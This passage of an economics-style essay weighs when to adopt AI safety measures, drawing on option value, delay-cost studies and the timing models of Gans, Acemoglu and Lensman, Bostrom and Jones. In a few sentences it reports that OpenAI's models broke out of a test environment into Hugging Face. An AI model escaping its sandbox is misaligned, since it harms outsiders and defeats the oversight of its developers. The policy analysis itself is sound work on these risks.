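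Critics made two further replies. The first was that the models left out inertia. A road lasts a long time and brings houses and factories with it, so building one today can raise the cost of cutting emissions for a century. The second was that the models left out induced learning, because they assumed that clean technology would improve at the same rate whether or not governments restricted emissions. If restrictions are what push companies to invent, a government that waits for better technology also delays it. The IPCC took this seriously but warned that the size of the effect was "far from clear".

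It also rejected the idea that later cuts meant waiting to see. Even the slower route required cleaner equipment whenever old plants came up for replacement, steady research from the start, and immediate use of any measure that paid for itself. Politicians who cited the economics of later cuts to justify doing nothing left out most of the plan.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014) draws on 16 studies containing 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair reach the same climate target, but one starts later. On average, each decade of delay raised the cost of reaching the target by about 40 percent. Econbrowser's *The Costs of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014) quotes two more of the report's figures, an average increase of 39 percent across 14 pairs with a ten-year delay and an increase of 37 percent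 per decade from a line fitted through 58 pairs.

The estimates behind the average vary widely. In one of the studies, a ten-year delay in pursuing a strict target raised costs by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model. The main analysis left out increases of 400 percent or more and could not include cases where delay put the target out of reach, so the 40 percent average may be too low for strict targets. There is also a problem in the other direction, because many of the models calculate the cheapest possible route. In those models a forced delay can never save money, since a late start was already among the options. The result that delay raises costs is therefore partly built into the method. Only the size of the increase is a finding, and it depends on what each model assumes about technology.

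The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the cheapest routes in the later studies also begin with a low carbon price that rises as technology improves. The Council of Economic Advisers found that it was expensive to do nothing for ten years and then suddenly impose a high price. A low early price gives companies a reason to stop building high-emission plants and invest in cleaner ones.

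The 40 percent figure is no use for AI. It amounts to less than 4 percent a year, and it depends on how the atmosphere behaves and how long power stations operate. AI safety has no agreed target like 450 parts per million, and without one nobody can work out how much faster a delayed effort would have to proceed.

The reasoning about construction is much more useful. Security features are cheapest to add when a company is constructing a building or a chip maker is designing a chip. Chips go out of date within a few years, far sooner than power stations, so a company that misses one generation can try to get the features into the next one if it asks the chip maker in time. Leaving shielding out of a data centre is a mistake that lasts longer.

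Induced learning probably matters even more for AI than for energy. Much of the benefit of clean technology goes to people other than its inventor, so companies invest too little in it unless policy gives them a reason. The same is true of safety techniques. When Anthropic makes a classifier cheaper and publishes the method, its rivals and the public share the gain. If a government defers a requirement until the safeguards are affordable, it removes one of the main reasons to bring their cost down.

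### A test for any measure

Four questions will place most measures on one side or the other.

1. What exactly will become cheaper, and who is making it so? Count a saving only if it will arrive regardless, like faster chips, or if a team already has the money to produce it.
2. What will the developer build, sell or publish during the delay that the measure would later have to undo?
3. Is the lead time shorter than the time left before anyone needs the measure? If it is longer, delay leaves a gap in protection however cheap the measure becomes.
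4. Will the measure still work by then?

Delay makes a measure cheaper if the savings from waiting exceed the cost of undoing what was done in the meantime. Deferring a measure to save money is worth considering only if there will still be enough time to put it in place and it will still work. If the answers differ between parts of a measure, it is better to decide on each part separately than to average them.

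An expensive jailbreak classifier can pass this test if someone is funding the redesign. The buildings and chips for SL5 fail because of their long lead times, though the accompanying daily restrictions pass. Holding back a model's weights fails because publication can't be undone. A law requiring outside audits passes only in part, since another year of experience may improve its wording but the training of auditors should not wait.

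## Valuing what can be learned by waiting

A measure can be worth deferring even if it will never get cheaper, because the decision-maker may learn in the meantime that it isn't needed. Economists have been estimating the value of that chance since the 1970s. They first used the idea to argue for leaving wild land alone. In AI policy, some people now use it to argue for slowing AI down, and others use it to argue against laws that would do so.

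### Where option value comes from

Zhao gives a simple case in *Real Options and Environmental Economics*. A project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year forever, with even odds, and the investor will know which by next year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the average income of $10 a year is worth $100 today, so investing now gains $16 on average. An investor who waits a year can decline the project if it will pay $5, and gains $150 − $84 = $66 if it will pay $15. With even odds, that is an average gain of $33, which is worth $30 today. Waiting is therefore worth almost twice as much as investing now, even though the project is profitable on average, because the investor avoids buying it when it would pay only $5 a year.

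*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this reasoning to the development of wilderness. A planner who expects to learn more about what the land is worth, and who cannot restore it after building on it, has an extra reason to preserve it for now. This holds even if the planner does not mind taking risks. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Environmental economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD describes three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn, so someone who expects to learn nothing by waiting gains no option value from it.

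Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. This assumption matters a great deal for AI.

Economists who study business investment developed a closely related idea. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest but can usually delay investing while they wait for information about prices and costs. His 1994 book with Avinash Dixit popularized this approach. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the approach related to his earlier work with Arrow.

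### Two irreversibilities

Pindyck also saw that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. A rule that makes power companies fit scrubbers to their chimneys uses up money that nobody will get back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait, but the pollution may also do damage that nobody can undo, which is a reason to act. People arguing about AI often consider only one of these when they apply option value.

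How much the first consideration matters depends on the measure. A developer that pauses training can restart at any time, so it commits to very little in advance, but a shielded data centre is a sunk cost once built. Laws are hard to undo for political reasons, and Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts political inflexibility alongside sunk money as an "economic irreversibility". He notes that in environmental problems, this kind of irreversibility often has a larger effect than irreversible damage, which would favour waiting. He then re-examines that result for a case more like a loss of control over AI, where the damage comes from crossing a tipping point that could be avoided.

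A climate example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests that waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon. AI does not fit neatly into either case, because learning and change are both fast. Researchers learn a lot from each new model, but developers replace their models so quickly that the lessons may be out of date within months.

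### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs 10 today and would completely prevent a harm of 200. The risk is real with probability 0.1. A decision-maker who had to choose between acting now and never acting would act, since the expected harm is 20.

Now suppose the decision-maker can also wait a year. Let h be the chance that a real risk strikes during that year, s the chance that the year reveals a real risk that has not yet struck, and K the cost of the measure by then. If the year reveals nothing, the decision-maker does nothing, and a real risk eventually does its full harm. Waiting then has an expected cost of

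0.1 × [200h + (1 − h)(sK + (1 − s)200)].

With h = 0.1, s = 1 and K = 10, this comes to 0.1 × (20 + 9) = 2.9. Waiting is much better than acting now because nine times out of ten there is no danger and the decision-maker keeps the money. Most of the 2.9 is harm that occurs during the year.

If one number changes at a time, waiting loses once h rises above about 0.47, s falls below about 0.58, or K rises above about 89. Those limits make waiting look very safe. But the numbers can all get worse together:

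| Change from the starting case | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | Wait |
| h rises to 0.3 | 6.7 | Wait |
| s falls to 0.75 | 7.2 | Wait |
| K rises to 20 | 3.8 | Wait |
| All three | 10.6 | Act now |

None of the three changes comes close to reversing the answer on its own, but together they do. They might well occur together, because if AI improves faster than expected, a real danger is more likely to cause harm within the year, evaluators have less time to notice it, and the measure has to cover more systems.

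The size of the harm matters even more. If it is 2,000 instead of 200, waiting loses once h passes about 0.045.

The probability that the risk is real matters less than one might expect. Acting now is better than never acting if that probability is above 0.05, but better than waiting only if it is above about 0.34. Between those figures, someone who treats the decision as now or never will take the measure when it would be better to wait. Experts who put the risk at 8 percent and at 30 percent disagree a great deal about AI, but both should wait, so they would do better to argue about h.

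Some measures also give temporary protection. Suppose a year of extra monitoring prevents any harm that year and still reveals whether the risk is real. If it costs c, the expected total cost is c + 0.1 × 10, or c + 1. This is better than waiting unprotected if c is below 1.9. A cheap, reversible measure is therefore often better than either of the original choices.

The example assumes that the measure works perfectly and that there are no false alarms. If one harmless case in five also led the decision-maker to take the measure, waiting would cost 4.7. The example covers only one year, although someone who waits once can wait again. It treats the harm as a sum of money that society could in principle absorb, which makes no sense for human extinction, and it ignores what users lose if the measure slows AI down. It also assumes that the decision-maker can buy protection immediately after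 a warning. Many measures take too long to build for that, so a later section adds preparation to the example. Finally, the example leaves out rivals, who can destroy option value by changing the situation while a developer waits.

Finally, the example assumes that whoever pays for the measure also bears the harm. A developer that bore only a quarter of the harm would face an expected loss of 5 and would never pay 10 to prevent it in advance, however high h was. It would still truthfully say that it planned to act once the danger was clear.

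### Learning from use and learning from time

In the worked example, the amount learned in a year doesn't depend on what anyone does during it. Several economists have built models of AI around the question of whether it does. They compare fast and slow adoption of AI. Slow adoption is itself a safety measure, so an argument for "delay" in these papers is an argument for taking a safety measure early.

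Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, and if AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so full adoption would show for certain whether AI is harmful.

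Suppose b is 1, d is 4, a gain in the second period counts for 90 percent of one in the first, and AI is harmful with probability 0.3. Adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, so a planner who could not learn would refuse it. But there is a 0.7 chance that AI proves safe and brings a second-period gain worth 0.9, and if it proves harmful the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43. Full adoption is worth it as long as the probability of harm is below about 0.39, compared with 0.25 if nobody could learn. (The formula in Gans's 2024 draft has a wrong sign, which would raise the limit to 0.61.)

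The answer changes if nobody can reverse adoption. At a probability of 0.3, the planner should now stay out altogether. At 0.2, a planner who could not learn would adopt AI everywhere, but one who can learn should stop at about 69 percent and wait for news. At 0.26, a planner who could not learn would refuse AI, but one who can learn should try it in about 47 percent of the economy. Gans's general results follow the same pattern. He compares them with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption:

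| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab, over time | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Each entry is relative to what the planner would do with no chance to learn. "Optimistic" means adoption looks worthwhile on present evidence. A sufficiently pessimistic planner will not adopt irreversible AI under either kind of learning.

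Gans makes a good case that laboratories miss some harms. A test can show whether a model gives students correct answers but not whether a generation of students will lose interest in learning. He is mainly concerned with misinformation, job losses and similar harms, which governments can respond to after they appear. His strongest argument for speed covers the reversible case, so it does not apply to a catastrophe.

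OpenAI's experience in 2026 also blurs his distinction. Models in a test environment broke into Hugging Face, which shows that developers can harm outsiders before releasing a stronger model. In September, OpenAI's agents found flaws through deliberate testing while training was on hold, so developers can evidently learn some important things without releasing a stronger model.

### Gradual adoption, trial releases and speed limits

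Unlike Gans, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assumed in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that evidence about danger arrives with time, regardless of how widely people use AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may reveal that the new technology has very harmful uses, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. The damage increases with the technology's capability.

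In this model, it is best to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors that would do the least damage. Adoption usually speeds up as years pass without a disaster. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if so, that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and each sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent.

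Surprisingly, the better technology should spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster, while most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a delay of a few years hardly affects them. This holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. If the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumed average wait of 20 years before a disaster, so they should not be read as forecasts. The wait matters because years without a disaster are good evidence of safety only if a real danger would probably have caused one by then. With an average wait of 20 years, one year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming only from 20 percent to about 19 percent. With an average wait of two years, it would lower the probability to about 13 percent.

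Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A single tax on its use would slow them all down, but it wouldn't change which sectors adopt it first, and the most profitable uses may be among the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that regulators could bar the technology from the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the evidence improves. That rule is sensible for AI in power grids or policing, but it would not have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI's models got out of a test and were not being used in any sector.

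Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied how a regulator could make a developer run a trial of the right size. The developer can release a model to a limited number of users, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm the model does to others. The first few users may provide the most information. In one version of their formula, a trial a quarter of the size needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of giving one.

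One possible solution is to make the developer pay for any damage, which is close to Zuckerberg's case for relying on legal liability. In the model, this works if the developer and society agree about the risk. A more optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. Charging for expected damage in advance doesn't solve this, because the right charge depends on the developer's private beliefs, and the developer can lower the charge by pretending to be worried. Liability also fails if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

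Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should cap the size of the trial and then either approve the AI model for everyone or order its withdrawal. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on small groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a product withdrawn after the trial does no further harm. That is roughly true of a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but false of a model whose weights have been published. Limiting the number of trial users also does not limit the damage from a model that can act on the internet by itself.

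*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm learns by scaling up a technology, which is irreversible, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it escapes some of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gains.

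They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in control, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The cap can stay where it is, which amounts to a pause, or rise quickly after good news, but it cannot fall below the scale the firm has already reached. The firm pays no tax if it stays within the cap.

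They proved that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and whatever preferences the model allows it to have. The intuition is that if a firm that likes risk more than society does still chooses to go slower than the cap, it either has seen something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society gains from its caution. They also proved that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that a regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to back down has little reason to take a rule seriously.

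The theorems concern the form of a rule and don't determine where to set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, along with monitoring and enforcement, to democratic debate. The model has one firm and no foreign rival. It also requires a measure of "scale" that a regulator can observe, and computing power may be a poor measure if AI systems are improving their own designs. Their main model includes only learning, but they note that the same kind of rule remains best if slower progress also gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe.

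Despite their different headline conclusions, these four models agree that when adoption is irreversible and looks worthwhile on present evidence, the chance to learn is a reason to hold some of it back, whether the learning comes from use or from time. They disagree about cases in which people can learn only through use and withdrawal is easy. A developer that wants to release an AI model in order to learn from it should therefore be able to say what it will learn that testing could not show, and how it would withdraw the model.

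### The case for waiting to regulate

Critics of early AI laws apply option value to the law instead of the technology. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) responds to the common worry that technology is moving faster than government. He argues that a regulator holds something like a financial option, because it can use its authority now or save it until it knows more. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to outweigh the loss. Rinehart adds that the public still has protection in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to product recalls, consumer protection powers and the courts.

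He is right that a badly aimed law is hard to correct, and he admits that the regulator's flexibility leaves companies unsure what rules they will face. His treatment of existential risk is much weaker. He writes that detection matters more than prevention there, but detection is valuable only if it comes early enough for someone to respond. In the worked example, perfect detection means s = 1. If no measure can work by the time the danger is visible, the harm still happens and K is in effect 200. Waiting then costs 20, the same as never acting.

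His argument also supports spending money on learning, though he says little about this. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how companies adopt AI, finds that more uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and running a small pilot. The pilot is better than waiting if what it teaches is worth more than it costs. A government that puts off a law could likewise pay for model testing or require companies to report incidents. If it does neither, it will have less new information when it reconsiders the law.

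Dean Ball made a more detailed case in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written while California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ball preferred to wait for clearer evidence of catastrophic risk, which he thought would lead to a better bill and probably a federal one. To believe that this would be too late, he argued, one has to believe three things:

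1. Models will jump from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be out of control, because someone publishes the weights, a company guards them badly, or a hostile group builds its own.
3. Governments will stand by while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible and the combination very unlikely. He pointed out that closed developers can watch how people use their models and cut off anyone who misuses them. He also recalled how quickly governments took control of daily life during the pandemic.

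One can support early action without believing all three conditions, as long as one gives them enough probability. Suppose the chance of a sudden jump is 0.5, the chance of losing control after it is 0.4, and the chance that governments then respond too slowly is 0.3. The chance that waiting is too late is then 0.06. With this value for h in the worked example, waiting is by far the better choice if the harm is 200, with an expected cost of about 2.1. If the harm is 2,000, the expected cost of waiting is about 12.9 and acting now is better. Ball's conclusion therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe would be as well as how unlikely it is.

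Events have since weakened his second point. OpenAI's models escaped in July without any malicious user for the company's monitoring to catch. That was arguably the kind of warning Ball wanted to wait for. The third point is still open, since the White House accord is more than indifference but much less than the pandemic response he had in mind.

### The reply from regulatory history

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the website Lawfare, law professor Tokson (2024) replies to critics who say that governments should not act on AI extinction risk because nobody can calculate it. He argues that regulators have never needed exact probabilities and have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification using estimates that were partly guesswork. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but argues that experts can still estimate the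 parts of the problem from experience, such as how often AI systems have pursued the wrong goal and what has happened to species that met more capable ones.

Tokson is clearly right that a rough estimate is often enough, since the worked example gives the same answer for any probability between 5 and 34 percent. But this doesn't answer Rinehart or Ball, because a person can accept a risk estimate of 10 percent, act on it without refining it, and still find that waiting a year is cheaper.

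Tokson therefore needs his second argument, that a serious chance of catastrophe justifies a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of acting now is a wasted 10 and the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 200, so maximin favors acting now. It would do so even if the risk were one in a million. Tokson avoids that result by limiting the strategy to risks that are more than trivial, but this again requires a judgment about probability. Maximin also gives no clear answer if the safety measure has a terrible worst case of its own, for example if careful developers slow down and a reckless one takes the lead.

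Maximin is most convincing when nobody can put even a rough range on the danger and the measure is cheap. SB 1047's supporters could argue that both conditions hold for basic safety requirements. Maximin is a poor reason for halting all AI development, because a halt would cause large losses and the people who bear them deserve some estimate of what they would get in return.

### Measures that postpone a failure

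A stranger argument implies that some safety measures should not be taken at all. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher, and she may then die when she falls instead of breaking a few bones.

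Their argument about AI has the same form. A serious failure will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. Safety measures delay the first failure, and AI keeps getting more powerful in the meantime. So safety measures make the expected outcome worse, and people should not take them. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject, though they think the conclusion is hard to avoid.

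The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would do 50 units of harm and a later one 200. A safeguard that only postpones the failure adds 150 units of harm, but one with more than a three in four chance of preventing it for good reduces the expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become that reliable, because they depend on fallible people and devices and each further improvement is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Those are fair reasons for pessimism about safeguards on increasingly powerful systems, but they don't make failure certain.

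The argument also assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful while the measure is in place. A pause or a limit on computing power is meant to prevent that, like telling the climber to stay at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this, since they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies their argument might support. The argument counts against safeguards that let developers keep making AI more powerful, and arguably in favour of slowing down.

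Some measures also make the fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if they help the climber get higher, because she can grab them as she falls. Backups and the ability to shut a model down quickly may work the same way. The argument is weaker once a fall would be fatal anyway, unless there are fates worse than extinction.

Counting only the first failure can mislead too. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but anyone would save it if the other attacks were going to happen regardless. They reply that destroying the village might put the town on its guard. For AI, this possibility of an early warning is the most serious part of the argument. The Hugging Face breach put much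 of the industry on its guard. If OpenAI's test environment had been slightly better, the first escape might have come later, from a stronger model.

That possibility doesn't justify leaving gaps open, because other people suffer the harm that provides the warning, and a developer can get warnings less harmfully by attacking its own defences. But it does mean that adopting a safeguard and making the release it allows are one decision. If a company trains a much more capable model six months earlier because it has better monitoring, the estimate of what the monitoring achieves should include the danger from those six months.

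## Weighing the benefits delay postpones against the risk it removes

The strongest safety measures, such as a pause or a speed limit, work by delaying more powerful AI. ("Delay" here again refers to AI, not to the safety measure.) If that AI would cure diseases, delaying it means losing lives as well as money, and a decision-maker has to weigh those deaths against the chance that going faster kills everyone. One philosopher and several economists have modelled this trade-off. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting decades, depending mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the danger and on whose lives count.

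### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare AI development to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient will probably die within months without the operation, but might die during it. Forgoing AI isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for later work.

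Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected life than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent.

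That number depends on the 1,400 years and on the assumption that the only alternative is never building superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same test would give a limit of 33 percent. Hardly anyone wants to wait forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an open-ended global ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, seem to favour building it eventually. So it is more useful to ask how long to wait.

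### When to stop waiting

Delaying an AI launch gives safety work time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Let m be the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes and P the chance that a launch kills everyone. Safety work reduces P at a rate r from its starting value P₀, so after t years P = P₀e^(−rt). Assume also that life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it are negligible by comparison.

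Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by rP per unit of time. It also means that some people die before the launch, at rate m. Their deaths cost them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m(1 − P). Waiting pays as long as rP is larger than m(1 − P), which means until

P = m / (m + r).

Suppose m is 0.025, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, and the launch risk starts at 20 percent. If r is 0.05, safety work removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, and the stopping point is a risk of 33 percent. The risk is already below that, so people should launch at once. If r is 0.25 (about 22 percent a year), they should wait until the risk falls to 9.1 percent, which takes about 3.2 years. If r is 2 (about 86 percent a year), they should wait until it falls to 1.2 percent, which takes only about 1.4 years.

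The wait is short when safety progress is very slow, because people die while waiting and get little safety in return. It is also short when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done. A long wait requires both moderate progress and a high starting risk. With a starting risk of 20 percent, no rate of progress r gives a wait much longer than 3.2 years. With a starting risk of 80 percent and r at 0.05, the wait is 17.5 years.

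Launching at once gives a person alive today an 80 percent chance of reaching the long life. With the best timing, the chance is 84 percent if safety progress is slow (r = 0.25) and 95 percent if it is faster (r = 2). The small gain in the slow case can easily mislead. If progress is slow because few people work on safety, hiring more of them would be much better than launching at a 20 percent risk.

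The rule is also sensitive to the annual mortality rate, m, and 0.025 is too high for short delays. It implies more than 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population. Using a single rate of 0.025 therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. Death rates are low in youth and rise steeply with age, so most of the deaths behind the 40-year average are decades away. With m at 0.0076, the wait in the r = 0.25 case rises from 3.2 years to 7.7, or perhaps 7 after allowing for the ageing of the people now alive, and immediate launch is no longer best in the slow case.

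Bostrom's other refinements change the r = 0.25 case by a few years at most. His full formula, which counts the years people live before launch, gives a wait of 3.3 years. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the wait to 3.7 years, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life but barely changes how bad it is to die soon. If life after launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 1.7 years. Even an infinitely better life would leave a wait of about five months, because launching too early lowers the chance of reaching it.

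Risk aversion pushes the other way. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With a degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, the wait of 1.7 years goes back up to about 2.7. (He also models safety progress that comes in phases and tests that reveal how dangerous a system is, which matter more for deciding when to slow down.)

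### If only humanity's survival counts

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can use the same rule with a different m. Ordinary deaths don't count, because new people replace those who die, so m becomes the yearly chance that something other than the launch wipes out humanity. The table compares the two views when the launch risk starts at 20 percent and the background extinction risk is 0.001 a year.

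| Safety progress (r) | Wait, if existing people's lives count | Risk at launch | Wait, if only humanity's survival counts | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 20% | 46 years | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 years | 9.1% | 15.7 years | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 1.2% | 3.0 years | 0.05% |

The two views differ on the length of the delay by less than two years if safety research is fast, and by almost half a century if it is slow. So people who disagree about ethics may still agree about a delay if they expect fast research.

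At the mortality rate of 0.025, about 32 percent of the people alive today would die during the 15.7-year wait, compared with 8 percent during the 3.2-year wait. The true figures would be lower because that rate is too high. The longer wait would reduce the chance that the launch kills everyone from 9.1 percent to 0.4 percent.

Bostrom took this wider view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile in theory if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss. In Binder's simple 2021 model of deployment risk, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same rule as above if "improvement" means growth in the chance of success, 1 − P.

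Nobody knows the background hazard, m, but the wait depends on it less than one might expect. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. Even with m that low, the wait at r = 0.25 would be about 43 years, not thousands, because each further year of research has less risk left to remove.

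The rule also shows why a threatened government might launch too early. A government that estimates its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would serve its own interests by launching once the risk falls to 3.8 percent, almost ten times the threshold that is best for humanity's survival. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 5 percent to 3 percent could then prompt a launch that humanity would have been better off postponing.

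### How much risk economists' models accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from income instead of longevity. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, so another year of AI has an expected cost of 6 percent of consumption and a benefit of 10 percent. By this reasoning, people should keep using AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

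In Jones's model, how long people should accept the danger from AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Suppose the danger of extinction is 1 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, ending up 55 times richer after taking a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, a common choice in economics, they should stop after 4.5 years, 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent chance. If the danger is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent and they should never start. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to show how the model works, so the results mainly show how easily the answer changes with the assumptions.

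In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar threshold in a model where extinction risk builds up as consumption rises. When risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

In Jones's second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and the largest risk worth taking is much higher if AI lengthens lives. With a risk aversion of 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent, and even infinite consumption justifies no more than 7.1 percent. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limit with faster growth rises to 29 percent. This is because extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while lives saved by medicine offset lives that a catastrophe might take.

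In the infinite-consumption case without medical gains, giving more weight to the future through a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. With those gains, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all the later generations live longer too. Jones explains this with a population in which the number of births is constant. If everyone lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and someone who simply adds up well-being would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction for that doubling. I would not put much policy weight on the 91 percent figure.

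The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and, as Jones says, many people would disagree.

These limits, like the 97 percent figure, are calculated for a choice between accepting AI and refusing it. Jones acknowledges that waiting while the risk falls may be better. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses for safety work and growth from sources other than advanced AI, and found a weaker case for accepting high risks.

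Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent,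 mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures don't count future generations, and giving them a modest weight raises the best level in the main case to 29.5 percent.

One percent of U.S. output is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model takes the development of AI as given, so it doesn't determine how long to delay. But spending that speeds up safety research raises r, which makes any delay more productive.

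### Whether faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that humanity's survival matters but doubt that going slowly protects it. In their basic model, all the danger is state hazard, which builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. Suppose the world needs 20 years to pass through a stretch of technology with a hazard of 0.01 a year. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 18 percent. Moving twice as fast cuts the time to 10 years and the chance to about 9.5 percent. If progress stops halfway, the hazard never ends and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

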